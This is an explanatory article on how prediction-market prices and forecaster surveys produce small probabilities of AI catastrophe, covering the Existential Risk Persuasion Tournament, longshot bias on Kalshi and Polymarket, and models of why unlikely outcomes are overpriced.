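# How reliable are very small probabilities of AI catastrophe from prediction markets and surveys?

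## Where small probabilities of AI catastrophe come from

Many estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill all or a large part of humanity are small, at a few percent or a fraction of one percent. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Instead, people estimate it in two main ways. On a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. In a survey or forecasting tournament, they give a probability themselves, and the organisers summarise the answers as a single figure. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are closer to surveys, since users enter probabilities without staking money and the platform combines them.

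### How a market arrives at 3 cents

A binary contract has two sides. YES pays one dollar if a stated event happens, and NO pays one dollar if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so anyone who holds both is sure of a dollar. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) explains that the software of Polymarket, a blockchain prediction market, always lets a user exchange one digital dollar for a pair of YES and NO shares.

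If YES sold for 3 cents and NO for 95, a trader could buy both for 98 cents and end up with a dollar. If the pair sold for $1.02, a trader could exchange a dollar for a pair, sell both halves and keep two cents. These trades push the two prices toward a sum of one dollar, which *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) treats as the equilibrium condition. At that sum, NO costs 97 cents when YES costs 3, and someone who thinks YES is overpriced can buy NO.

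Traders set the prices in a prediction market. A maker posts an offer, and a taker accepts it. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. On May 7, 2025, a taker there could pay 32 cents for YES on the claim that US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April, or 72 cents for NO. Together they cost $1.04. The extra four cents are the gap between the 32-cent asking price for YES and the highest bid for it, 28 cents, which is why NO cost 72. A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could bid 30, which would let someone else buy NO for 70, but no one might accept the bid. The last trade was at 28 cents, which Kalshi displayed as 28%, though someone else might have used the midpoint, 30%. The choice hardly matters for a claim near even odds, but the same four-cent gap around a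 3-cent contract would run from 1 cent to 5.

A price of 3 cents is read as a 3% chance because a buyer would break even on average at that probability. Let *q* be the chance that the event happens. A buyer of YES at 3 cents gains 97 cents with probability *q* and loses 3 cents otherwise, so the expected profit in dollars is 0.97*q* − 0.03(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.03, which is zero when *q* is 3%. People who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, people who think it is lower have a reason to sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the same convention with a 30-cent contract and a 30% chance. Fan and colleagues say the convention requires traders to care only about expected profit, however risky the bet, and to value a dollar later as much as a dollar now.

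Even then, the price need not equal traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues describe a 2006 model by the economist Charles Manski in which every trader bets everything on the side that looks better. With equal stakes and a price of 3 cents, the market clears when 3% of the traders hold YES and 97% hold NO. The YES buyers must put the chance above 3% and the NO buyers must put it below, but the model doesn't restrict their beliefs any further. If the YES buyers are barely above 3% and the NO buyers are at zero, the average belief is 0.09%. If the YES buyers are certain and the NO buyers are just under 3%, it is 5.9%. In some other models, the price matches the average belief more closely. The two are equal when traders size their bets to maximise the logarithm of their wealth and beliefs spread symmetrically around the average. But symmetry is unlikely near zero, where beliefs can be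 much further above the average than below it.

Researchers can check market prices against results. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, and likewise at every other probability. Bürgi and colleagues sorted prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts and recorded how often the contracts at each price paid out. Contracts with higher prices paid out more often, but at low prices the payout rate differed systematically from the price. This kind of check needs many events. If prices are well calibrated, about three of 100 contracts priced at 3 cents should pay out, but one or five would not be very surprising.

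### How a survey arrives at one number

A survey asks people for their probabilities directly, without any trading. The organisers then summarise the answers, normally with the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) or the mean (the sum divided by the number of people). For small probabilities the two can differ greatly. Suppose five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. The median is 0.4% and the mean is 6.7%, nearly all of it due to the person who answered 30%. If that person changes their answer to 60%, the mean rises to 12.7% and the median remains 0.4%.

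Real answers show the same pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 655 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, within 100 years. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 14.4%, and a headline could accurately use either.

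Small percentages are also hard to grasp intuitively, and odds sometimes help. Dividing 100 by the percentage gives the odds, so 0.38% is 100/0.38, or about 1 in 260. Bookmakers would write this as about 262 to 1 against, because they count losing cases against winning ones, but the difference is negligible near zero. The tenfold difference between 0.38% and 0.038% is harder to mistake for rounding when they are written as 1 in 260 and 1 in 2,600.

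### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Much of the evidence on small AI probabilities comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts or superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-run questions. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological part of the tournament with FRI, the superforecasters had either earned the label in a 2015 study or been top performers in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. FRI recruited the experts through advertising and through existential risk organisations, university departments and research labs. Rose Hadshar, in a companion piece on AI risk, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Williams reports the reverse.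 Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, far more than people spend on a questionnaire.

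FRI promised prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, but participants could not wait until 2100 to be paid. For the distant questions, they also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and earned more the closer they came, a method called reciprocal scoring. It rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may or may not go along with knowledge of the risk. People who scored well on it gave lower estimates. Hadshar reports a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100 among the top fifth of superforecasters, and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

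Here, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction means that AI wipes out humanity or reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people. The medians in the AI rows below come from Hadshar, and those in the any-cause rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

| Median forecast, 2022 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
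|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) | 1.1% (1 in 91) |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (1 in 260) | 3% (1 in 33) |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% (1 in 47) | 12% (1 in 8) |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% (1 in 100) | 6% (1 in 17) |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% (1 in 11) | 20% (1 in 5) |

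In the AI rows, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists. Twenty-nine of them answered the extinction question, so the 3% that people quote is the median of 29 answers. Superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from causes without human involvement. These sum to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes together. FRI asked about the total separately, and the medians for individual causes need not sum to the median for the total. Some participants may also have had other causes in mind.

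Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because the embarrassment of a wrong forecast was so far off. Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the table shows opinions as of that date.

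### What a factor of ten is worth

Probabilities of 0.1% and 1% can lead to opposite decisions, even though they are hard to tell apart on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. This is because the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.1% risk is an expected loss of 8 million, counting only people alive now and not later generations.

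Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety programme costs $4 trillion and would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the programme saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $500,000 each. If the risk is 0.1%, it saves 800,000, at $5 million each. A government willing to pay up to $2 million per life should fund the programme at 1% but not at 0.1%, and the break-even risk is 0.25%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is a little above that. If some quirk of the procedure had doubled their estimate, the figure without it would be 0.19%, and the government should not fund the programme. An error of less than a fifth of a percentage point would therefore have changed the decision.

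Economists already use these numbers in such calculations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth, and one of its scenarios uses the superforecasters' 0.38%. Clancy asked whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also brings engineered pandemics closer. He estimated the XPT experts' annual extinction risk at 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figure makes faster science not worthwhile for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while the superforecasters' figure does so only for someone who values the future enormously.

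### When a small number carries information

The apparent precision of a 0.38% forecast could come from the risk itself or from how the question was asked. Here, a number "carries information" to the extent that it passes three tests.

The wording test checks whether an estimate stays the same when the question is asked another way. A chance of 0.1% is the same as a chance of 1 in 1,000, so asking for odds instead of percentages shouldn't change the answer. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about extinction in odds, the estimates were about a million times lower. If a group's estimate changes that much with the format of the question, it mostly reflects the format.

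The tenfold test compares risks that differ by a factor of ten and checks whether the answers differ by a similar factor. A person who uses "1%" to mean "very unlikely" will give 1% to an asteroid strike, a nuclear war and an AI takeover alike. The XPT superforecasters did distinguish between risks below 1%. Their AI figure was about five times their nuclear figure, which was about 17 times their figure for natural causes. These gaps may still not match the real ones, and the only clean check is to ask about events with known frequencies, such as lottery wins. FRI also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of each answer may reflect a general outlook on danger.

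Forecasts can also be checked against outcomes, where outcomes exist, but a simple accuracy rate can mislead. Polymarket has advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month ahead, counting a market as right if its price was on the correct side of 50 cents. But Fan and colleagues point out that 74% of its settled YES/NO markets ended in NO, so a low price usually counts as right whatever it is based on. When they looked only at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, prices one day before the first report were on the correct side of 50 cents for 56% of them. For events with a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who always answers "no" is right 99% of the time without providing any information.

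Extinction forecasts can't be checked against outcomes, so accuracy has to be tested on related questions. Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with events. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, which supports using medians. Individuals, however, did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Accuracy on the resolved questions showed no correlation with views on long-run risk, so it gives little reason to prefer an extinction estimate of 0.38% to one of 3%, or the reverse. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

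## How much longshots are overpriced in betting and prediction markets

Unlike extinction forecasts, bets on horses, elections and the weather settle quickly, so researchers can compare the odds on longshots with how often they win. Much of the early evidence came from racetracks, where a horse's odds depend on its share of the money bet and so imply a probability of winning. Since Richard Griffith published a study of American horse-race bettors in 1949, researchers have often found a favorite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less per dollar than bets on likely ones. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) cites Mukhtar Ali's 1977 study of more than 20,000 races, in which bettors overestimated low chances of winning and underestimated high ones.

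The bias isn't universal. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) mentions studies of American baseball and ice hockey betting that found the reverse. The measured size of the bias also depends on how researchers average their results, which matters a great deal in the much larger records from Kalshi and Polymarket.

### Losing money at a price that is too low

A return is the profit or loss divided by the price paid. A probability error is the share of contracts that pay out minus their average price, in percentage points. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of 5-cent contracts that win 3% of the time. The price is two points too high, but buyers lose 40% of their money. If 95-cent contracts win 98% of the time, the price is three points too low, yet buyers gain only about 3%.

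At any single price, the return and the probability error (the winning rate minus the price) have the same sign, but their averages over a range of prices can have opposite signs. For example, suppose a 1-cent contract never wins and a 9-cent contract wins 11% of the time. Buyers of the first lose 100%, while buyers of the second get back an average of 11 cents for every 9 they spend, a gain of about 22%. The average of the two returns is about −39%, which looks like severe overpricing. But the average price is 5 cents and the average winning rate is 5.5%, so the prices are half a point too low on average.

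Someone who bought one 1-cent contract and one 9-cent contract would spend 10 cents and get back 11 on average, a gain of 10%. Someone who put the same amount of money into each, by buying nine 1-cent contracts for every 9-cent one, would lose 39% on average. Both averages are correct, but neither shows whether a price of 3 cents overstates a probability. That depends on how often contracts that cost about 3 cents win.

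### Two sizes of bias on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues recorded the last trade price in each of their 46,282 Kalshi contracts, along with earlier prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days before closing. They counted the YES and NO sides of each trade separately, which gave them 313,972 prices, a third of which were 10 cents or less. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final gap of more than 20 cents between the best buying and selling offers, and markets open for less than a day.

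Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains. Across all prices, the average return was −31% for takers and −10% for makers. Takers bought 56% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less.

Across the whole sample, the average return before fees was −20%. Traders on Kalshi as a group lose money only to fees, but this average is negative because it gives every contract equal weight, regardless of price. When a 2-cent contract expires worthless, its buyer loses 100%, while the buyer of the opposing 98-cent contract gains the same 2 cents, a return of only about 2%.

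Jonathan Becker's *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports smaller errors across 72.1 million Kalshi trades. Contracts at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so their buyers lost about 16%. Buyers of YES contracts at 1 cent lost 41%, which means those contracts won about 0.6% of the time.

Much of the gap between 60% and 16% comes from comparing different prices. The figure from Bürgi and colleagues covers prices from 1 to 10 cents, and percentage losses can be much larger at 1 cent than at 5, as they were in Becker's data. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the pricing errors of YES contracts, with the error in cents equal to −1.74 plus 0.034 times the price. The error at 5 cents is therefore about −1.6 cents, which means the contract would win 3.4% of the time and its buyers would lose 31% on average. A straight line is a crude guide near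 zero, but 31% is a fairer comparison with Becker's 16%.

Fees explain a little more. Kalshi charged takers a fee per contract of 7% × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars. A taker buying 100 contracts at 5 cents each would pay $5 plus a 34-cent fee. At Becker's winning rate, the fee would raise the loss from 16% to 22%. Bürgi and colleagues included this fee in their 60% figure but not in the fitted line.

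The rest of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. Bürgi and colleagues used at most one price per contract per day, so a quiet market counted as much as a busy one. Becker counted trades, so busy markets dominate. The studies also cover different topics, because Kalshi began taking sports bets in early 2025 and Bürgi and colleagues' sample ends that April. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used Becker's method of collecting data and found that sports made up two-thirds of Kalshi trades through the end of 2025. Sports prices in that sample were close to the true frequencies during the last two days before closing. If Becker's trades have a similar mix, that alone would make the measured bias smaller.

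Last trades before closing may also exaggerate the overpricing, though the effect seems modest, since the outcome is sometimes almost known by then. These trades make up 29% of the YES prices in the sample of Bürgi and colleagues. Based on lines fitted to separate days, a 5-cent YES contract is overpriced by 1.8 cents at the last trade, 1.4 cents a day earlier and 1.5 cents ten days earlier.

Suppose the different losses all applied at a price of 3 cents. A loss of 16% would mean a winning rate of 2.5%, a loss of 31% would mean 2.1%, and a loss of 60% would mean 1.2%. Even the largest of these corrections divides the probability by only 2.5, so it would not reduce a 3% risk to 0.3%.

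Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is weakening, because the slope of their line fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in 2025. The improvement is in expensive contracts. According to their lines, a 95-cent YES contract was 2.8 cents too cheap in 2024 and 0.1 cents too cheap in 2025. A 5-cent YES contract was 1.6 cents too expensive in 2024 and 1.7 cents too expensive in 2025, so the lines provide no evidence that cheap YES contracts have become more accurate.

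This distinction matters because the cheap side of a catastrophe contract is normally YES. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too heavily on YES in markets that mostly settle NO. That fits Becker's finding of a large loss on YES contracts bought at 1 cent.

Bürgi and colleagues, however, cite a 2019 study by Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz that found no longshot bias in prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a much older exchange that charged no fees.

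### Three answers from Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. For every purchase in a settled market, they calculated what the buyer would have made, before fees, by holding the contract to the end. Purchases below 10 cents totaled $273.6 million, at an average price of 1.17 cents.

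Polymarket groups related markets into what it calls events. The event "Presidential Election Winner 2024", for example, contained a separate market for each candidate. An average can therefore give the same weight to each market, each dollar or each event, and the choice changes the result.

| Purchases below 10 cents | Average return | 95% interval | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per market | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.24 points |
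| Equal weight per dollar | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | −0.23 points |
| Equal weight per event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.20 points |

A positive probability error means that contracts won more often than their prices implied. In the dollar row, this error weights each contract bought equally, rather than each dollar. The market row is a real example of the puzzle with the 1-cent and 9-cent contracts, because the average return is negative even though the average price was slightly too low.

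Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe changed one set of weights at a time to find out why the event row has the opposite sign. Giving each event equal weight, instead of each market, raised the return by 10.3 points, while changing the weights of markets within each event made almost no difference. An event with 40 markets counts 40 times in the market average but once in the event average, and events with many markets tended to have worse longshot returns. In events with 26 or more markets, the average market's longshots lost 34%. The relationship isn't smooth, though, since longshots in events with two to five markets gained 40%.

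Weighting every dollar equally, instead of every event, lowered the return by 23.4 percentage points, because bettors spent most heavily on longshots in events where longshots did badly. The dollar-weighted return is also very uncertain, because a winning 1-cent contract pays a hundred times its price, so a few large bets on surprise winners can shift the total. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts priced above 2 cents and below 10, the loss per dollar was 23.75%, with an interval from 12.81% to 34.69%. This is firmer evidence that bettors overpay for contracts at those prices.

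The evidence that longshots are overpriced is weaker for prices below 5 cents. The return was −17.94% per dollar, −0.53% with markets weighted equally, and +8.04% with events weighted equally, and the interval around −0.53% includes zero. Many prices and forecasts for AI catastrophe are below 5 cents or 5%, so the Polymarket results don't justify automatically lowering all of them.

The dollar average measures how longshot bettors did as a group. The market average describes the typical contract, but it counts one surprise many times if that surprise settles many related markets. The event average counts each surprise once, but it gives a trivial event as much weight as a presidential election. No weighting is clearly best for interpreting the price of a single contract, and it makes more sense to look for contracts on similar subjects.

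| Longshot return by category | Equal weight per market (95% interval) | Equal weight per dollar (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.34% (−23.30% to −9.39%) | −46.15% (−68.34% to −23.96%) |
| Tech | −20.68% (−35.74% to −5.63%) | −18.91% (−42.29% to +4.46%) |
| Crypto | −14.84% (−17.81% to −11.87%) | −12.63% (−19.84% to −5.41%) |
| Finance | −2.62% (−11.45% to +6.22%) | −72.40% (−93.32% to −51.48%) |
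| Weather | −25.15% (−32.30% to −18.00%) | +24.74% (+2.49% to +47.00%) |
| Sports | +2.43% (−0.93% to +5.79%) | +18.11% (−74.68% to +110.91%) |

Longshot buyers in Politics clearly lost money under both weightings. If the 46% loss applied to a 3-cent contract, it would win about 1.6% of the time. In Tech, probably the nearest category to AI, both averages are close to −20%, but the interval for the dollar-weighted average includes zero, and only 3,647 markets had longshot purchases, 0.6% of the total. Sports shows no overall loss on longshots, but its dollar-weighted average is very imprecise, with an interval that runs from losing three-quarters of the money to more than doubling it.

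As on Kalshi, takers did worse than makers. When each market is weighted equally, takers lost 31% on longshots and makers lost 3.5%. The gap was much smaller when each dollar is weighted equally, with takers losing 22% and makers 18%. Traders who wait for a better price therefore lose less on longshots, but they still lose money.

### How the error changes with time and subject

Le compared 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with their outcomes, sorted by subject and by the time left before closing. For each group, Le fitted the equation

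log(*w*/(1 − *w*)) = *a* + *b* log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the price in dollars and *w* is the winning rate. If *a* is zero and *b* is one, prices match outcomes. If *b* is above one, prices sit too close to 50 cents, which makes longshots too expensive and favorites too cheap.

For Kalshi politics contracts more than a month from closing, *b* was 1.73. Ignoring *a*, the estimated odds of winning are the odds implied by the price, raised to the power 1.73. A 10-cent price implies odds of 1/9, and (1/9)^1.73 is about 0.022, so the contract would win about 2.2% of the time. This correction is much larger than any in the Kalshi comparison above, but including *a* could shift the answer either way, and Le estimates that about half the variation in slopes between groups is noise.

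Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.45. On Kalshi, sports contracts were close to accurate in the last two days but had a slope of 1.74 more than a month before closing. Weather prices had slopes below one in the last two days, meaning they were too extreme. So the favorite-longshot bias was strongest in politics and, for most subjects, long before contracts closed.

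We can't assume Le's results hold for contracts priced below 5 cents, such as a 3-cent contract on AI catastrophe. Le dropped every trade below 5 cents or above 95 because a one-cent change at those prices has an outsized effect on the equation.

Moshrefi studied the last hours of trading using 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and May 2026. In ice hockey, prices between four hours and half an hour before the market closed matched winning rates almost exactly. Contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents in the last ten minutes almost never won.

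That sudden change may come largely from sorting trades by the time left before the game ends. When a trailing hockey team scores a late equaliser, the game goes to overtime, and trades from just before the goal no longer count as being in the last ten minutes. The trailing teams still counted there are mostly those that never caught up. Moshrefi instead suggests that traders pay extra to escape losing bets, but the sorting could produce a similar pattern even if prices were fair.

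Qiu and Qiu studied 21,697 Polymarket contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities, covering 2,189 city-days between December 2025 and July 2026. Each contract covers one temperature range, and exactly one range wins. Forty-eight hours before the warmest part of the day, contracts priced at up to 10 cents were about 0.9 points too expensive. The error shrank as the warmest part of the day approached, and between nine and three hours beforehand these contracts were slightly too cheap.

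The larger error was in favorites. Six hours beforehand, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were about ten points too expensive, the opposite of the usual finding that favorites are too cheap.

Qiu and Qiu then tested whether betting against the overpriced longshots would have been profitable. They simulated 11,924 purchases of NO, at $10 each, between 48 and 30 hours beforehand, using July prices that were not part of the earlier estimates. NO won 97.8% of the time, but each contract cost nearly the $1 it would pay, and the purchases lost 0.13% before fees and 0.23% after. They would have gained nearly 1% before fees if the longshots had still been 0.9 points too expensive, so a small bias in one period may not persist into the next.

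### How far these contracts are from a rare disaster

Most of the contracts in these samples closed soon after people traded them. Of the 46,282 Kalshi contracts, 19,338 had a price only for the day they closed, and another 12,861 had prices only for that day and the day before. Only 6,754 traded every day from ten days before closing, the earliest point in the sample. On Polymarket, crypto accounted for 67% of purchases. The Intrade exchange provides evidence on more distant events, but it concerns a separate reason for high prices, which is that money is tied up until the events settle.

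Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could calculate returns only for markets that had settled by March 29, 2026, so a contract on AI extinction by 2100 would not have entered their averages. The choice of dates also greatly affects the results for shorter contracts. When they kept only markets due to close at least 90 days before the end of their data, the average longshot return with each market weighted equally rose from −6.3% to +30.7%, while the return per dollar fell slightly, to −24.4%.

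The contracts' subjects are also a poor match for AI catastrophe. Neither exchange has a main category for disasters, and many of the low-priced contracts concern tomorrow's temperature or the most downloaded app. Such questions often have a list of possible answers, of which only one can win. Just over half the YES prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected came from events of this kind. If a market has ten temperature ranges, one of them must win, and traders only have to work out which. No disaster has to happen, so a hundred contracts on different disasters could all settle NO even if every price were right.

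Stand-alone questions, which have only one contract, are closer in form to a question about AI catastrophe, and their cheap contracts look less overpriced. On Polymarket, bets on longshots in single-market events lost 2.3%, but most of those events are probably about crypto prices, which limits the comparison. On Kalshi, the fitted line for stand-alone questions implies that a 5-cent YES contract is overpriced by about 0.4 cents, compared with 1.7 cents in events where only one outcome could win. The 0.4-cent estimate is imprecise and consistent with no overpricing.

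## Why bettors and traders overpay for unlikely outcomes

Buyers of longshots lose money in many markets, and their losses are consistent with several explanations. Bettors may overestimate the chances of unlikely events, or they may know the chances and enjoy betting at long odds anyway. A price can also end up too high simply because traders disagree. The cause affects how to interpret a low probability, because errors of judgment could also appear in survey answers, while the pleasure of gambling should not affect someone who only has to state a probability.

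### Misjudging the chances or enjoying the odds

In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people choosing between gambles give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Economists since the 1960s have favored the rival explanation that bettors judge the chances correctly but like risk. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) tested the two explanations against each other using records of all 6.4 million starts in American horse races from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%, while bets on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%.

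Simple bets on the winner can't show whether bettors overpay for longshots because they misjudge the odds or because they value a large win so highly. Suppose horses at 100 to 1 win one race in 250. A one-dollar bet returns $101 when the horse wins, or about 40 cents on average. A bettor may accept this because they think the horse wins one race in 101, which would make the bet fair. Or they may know the true rate and value a $100 win 250 times as much as keeping the dollar. A researcher who is free to choose either the beliefs or the tastes at each price can fit every such bet exactly.

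Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to compound bets, such as the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Suppose horse A is at 4 to 1 and horse B is at 9 to 1. If bettors care only about average profit, these odds imply that they think A has a 1 in 5 chance of winning and B a 1 in 10 chance. If A wins, B's chance of coming second is its 10% divided by the remaining 80%, or 1 in 8. These bettors would give "A then B" a chance of 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, or odds of 39 to 1. The same steps give 44 to 1 for "B then A". Snowberg and Wolfers found these average odds for such pairs. If a taste for risk were the cause, bettors would accept worse value on these riskier bets, and the odds would be shorter.

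They repeated the comparison on about 200,000 exactas and on two other kinds of compound bet. The errors below are percentages of the actual price.

| Compound bet | Average error if bettors misjudge chances | Average error if bettors like risk | Share of bets where misjudgment predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta (first two, in order) | 28.0% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| Quinella (first two, either order) | 36.3% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
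| Trifecta (first three, in order) | 57.4% | 100% | 71.1% |

Misjudgment fits the prices better than a taste for risk in each comparison, though only narrowly for quinellas. Both explanations leave large errors, and neither fits exacta prices well at long odds. The result also depends on the assumption that bettors judge each stage of a compound bet separately. If they judged the chance of the whole combination at once, both explanations would predict the same prices, and the test could not distinguish them.

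For win bets, Snowberg and Wolfers found that a simple curve describes the overweighting closely. If *p* is the true probability and *w* is the weight bettors give it, then

ln *w* = −(−ln *p*)^0.928.

By this formula, bettors treat a 5% chance as 6.3% and a 1% chance as 1.6%. Inverting the formula converts a price of 3 cents into a probability of 2.1%. The data stop at odds of about 200 to 1, so the curve is a guess for probabilities much below 0.5%.

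Evidence from team sports suggests instead that bettors like long odds. In *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020) compared two kinds of bet on the same 36,609 basketball and American football games. A moneyline bet is on which team will win, so a bet on the weaker team has long odds. In a spread bet, the bookmaker gives the weaker team a head start in points, chosen to make each side about an even bet. If bettors overrated weak teams, they should overpay for them in both kinds of bet. But the longshot bias appeared only in moneyline bets, so Moskowitz and Vasudevan conclude that bettors know how good the teams are and like lottery-like payoffs.

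This doesn't quite rule out misjudgment, because a bettor could estimate the likely margin correctly and still overrate the chance of an upset. The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. Moskowitz and Vasudevan's preferred model is a later version of prospect theory, in which people still give small probabilities too much weight, but out of preference rather than misjudgment. Snowberg and Wolfers accept that their own curve could also describe preferences. Both studies find that people give small chances too much weight when they bet, but neither can show whether the same people would overstate those chances in a survey.

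### How disagreement alone can raise a price

Longshots can be overpriced even if traders are right on average and get no thrill from gambling. The economist Mukhtar Ali showed this in 1977 for races between two horses. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, independently derived the same result for prediction markets, using the model described earlier in which each trader stakes a fixed budget on whichever side looks better.

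Give every trader one dollar, let *P* be the price of YES, and let *s* be the share of traders who put the chance above *P*. Each of them buys 1/*P* YES contracts, and everyone else buys 1/(1 − *P*) NO contracts. Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract, so

*s*/*P* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *P*),

which holds only when *s* = *P*. At a price of 5 cents, 5% of the traders think the chance is above 5% and the other 95% think it is below.

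A market can overprice an unlikely outcome even when traders are right on average. Suppose the true chance is 3%, traders' beliefs are spread evenly between zero and 6%, and each trader has a dollar to spend. At 3 cents, half of them would want YES, and a dollar would buy 33 YES contracts but barely one NO contract. Demand for YES would far exceed demand for NO, so the price would have to rise to 5.7 cents, where only 5.7% of traders still want YES. That price is nearly twice the average belief and close to the highest.

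As in the earlier 3-cent example, the price alone gives only a range for the average belief. At a price of *P*, the range is from *P*² to 2*P* − *P*², so at 5 cents the average belief could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%.

Manski points out that these limits are closer together when the price is near zero than when it is in the middle. They are 9.5 percentage points apart at 5 cents and 50 points apart at 50 cents. For small risks, though, the ratio between the limits usually matters more, and it grows as the price falls. The upper limit is 3 times the lower one at 50 cents, 39 times at 5 cents, and 199 times at 1 cent, where the average belief could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.99%.

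Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, objected that the extreme cases need traders to fall into two opposed camps, when most groups probably have beliefs clustered around one value. He also questioned the assumption that people bet everything they have. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, made a similar reply. Both papers consider traders with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. Such traders bet little when the price is close to their own belief. Someone with wealth *y* who puts the chance at *q* buys

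*y*(*q* − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *P*))

A negative number of YES contracts means NO contracts. If a YES contract costs 5 cents, a trader with $1,000 who thinks the probability is 6% spends about $10 on 210 YES contracts. In Manski's model, the same trader would spend all $1,000 on 20,000 of them.

Purchases of YES and NO must match, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. That happens only when *P* equals the average of traders' beliefs *q*, weighted by wealth. In the example with beliefs between zero and 6%, traders of equal wealth would set a price of exactly 3 cents. If wealthier traders hold different beliefs from everyone else, the price will be closer to their beliefs than an unweighted average would be.

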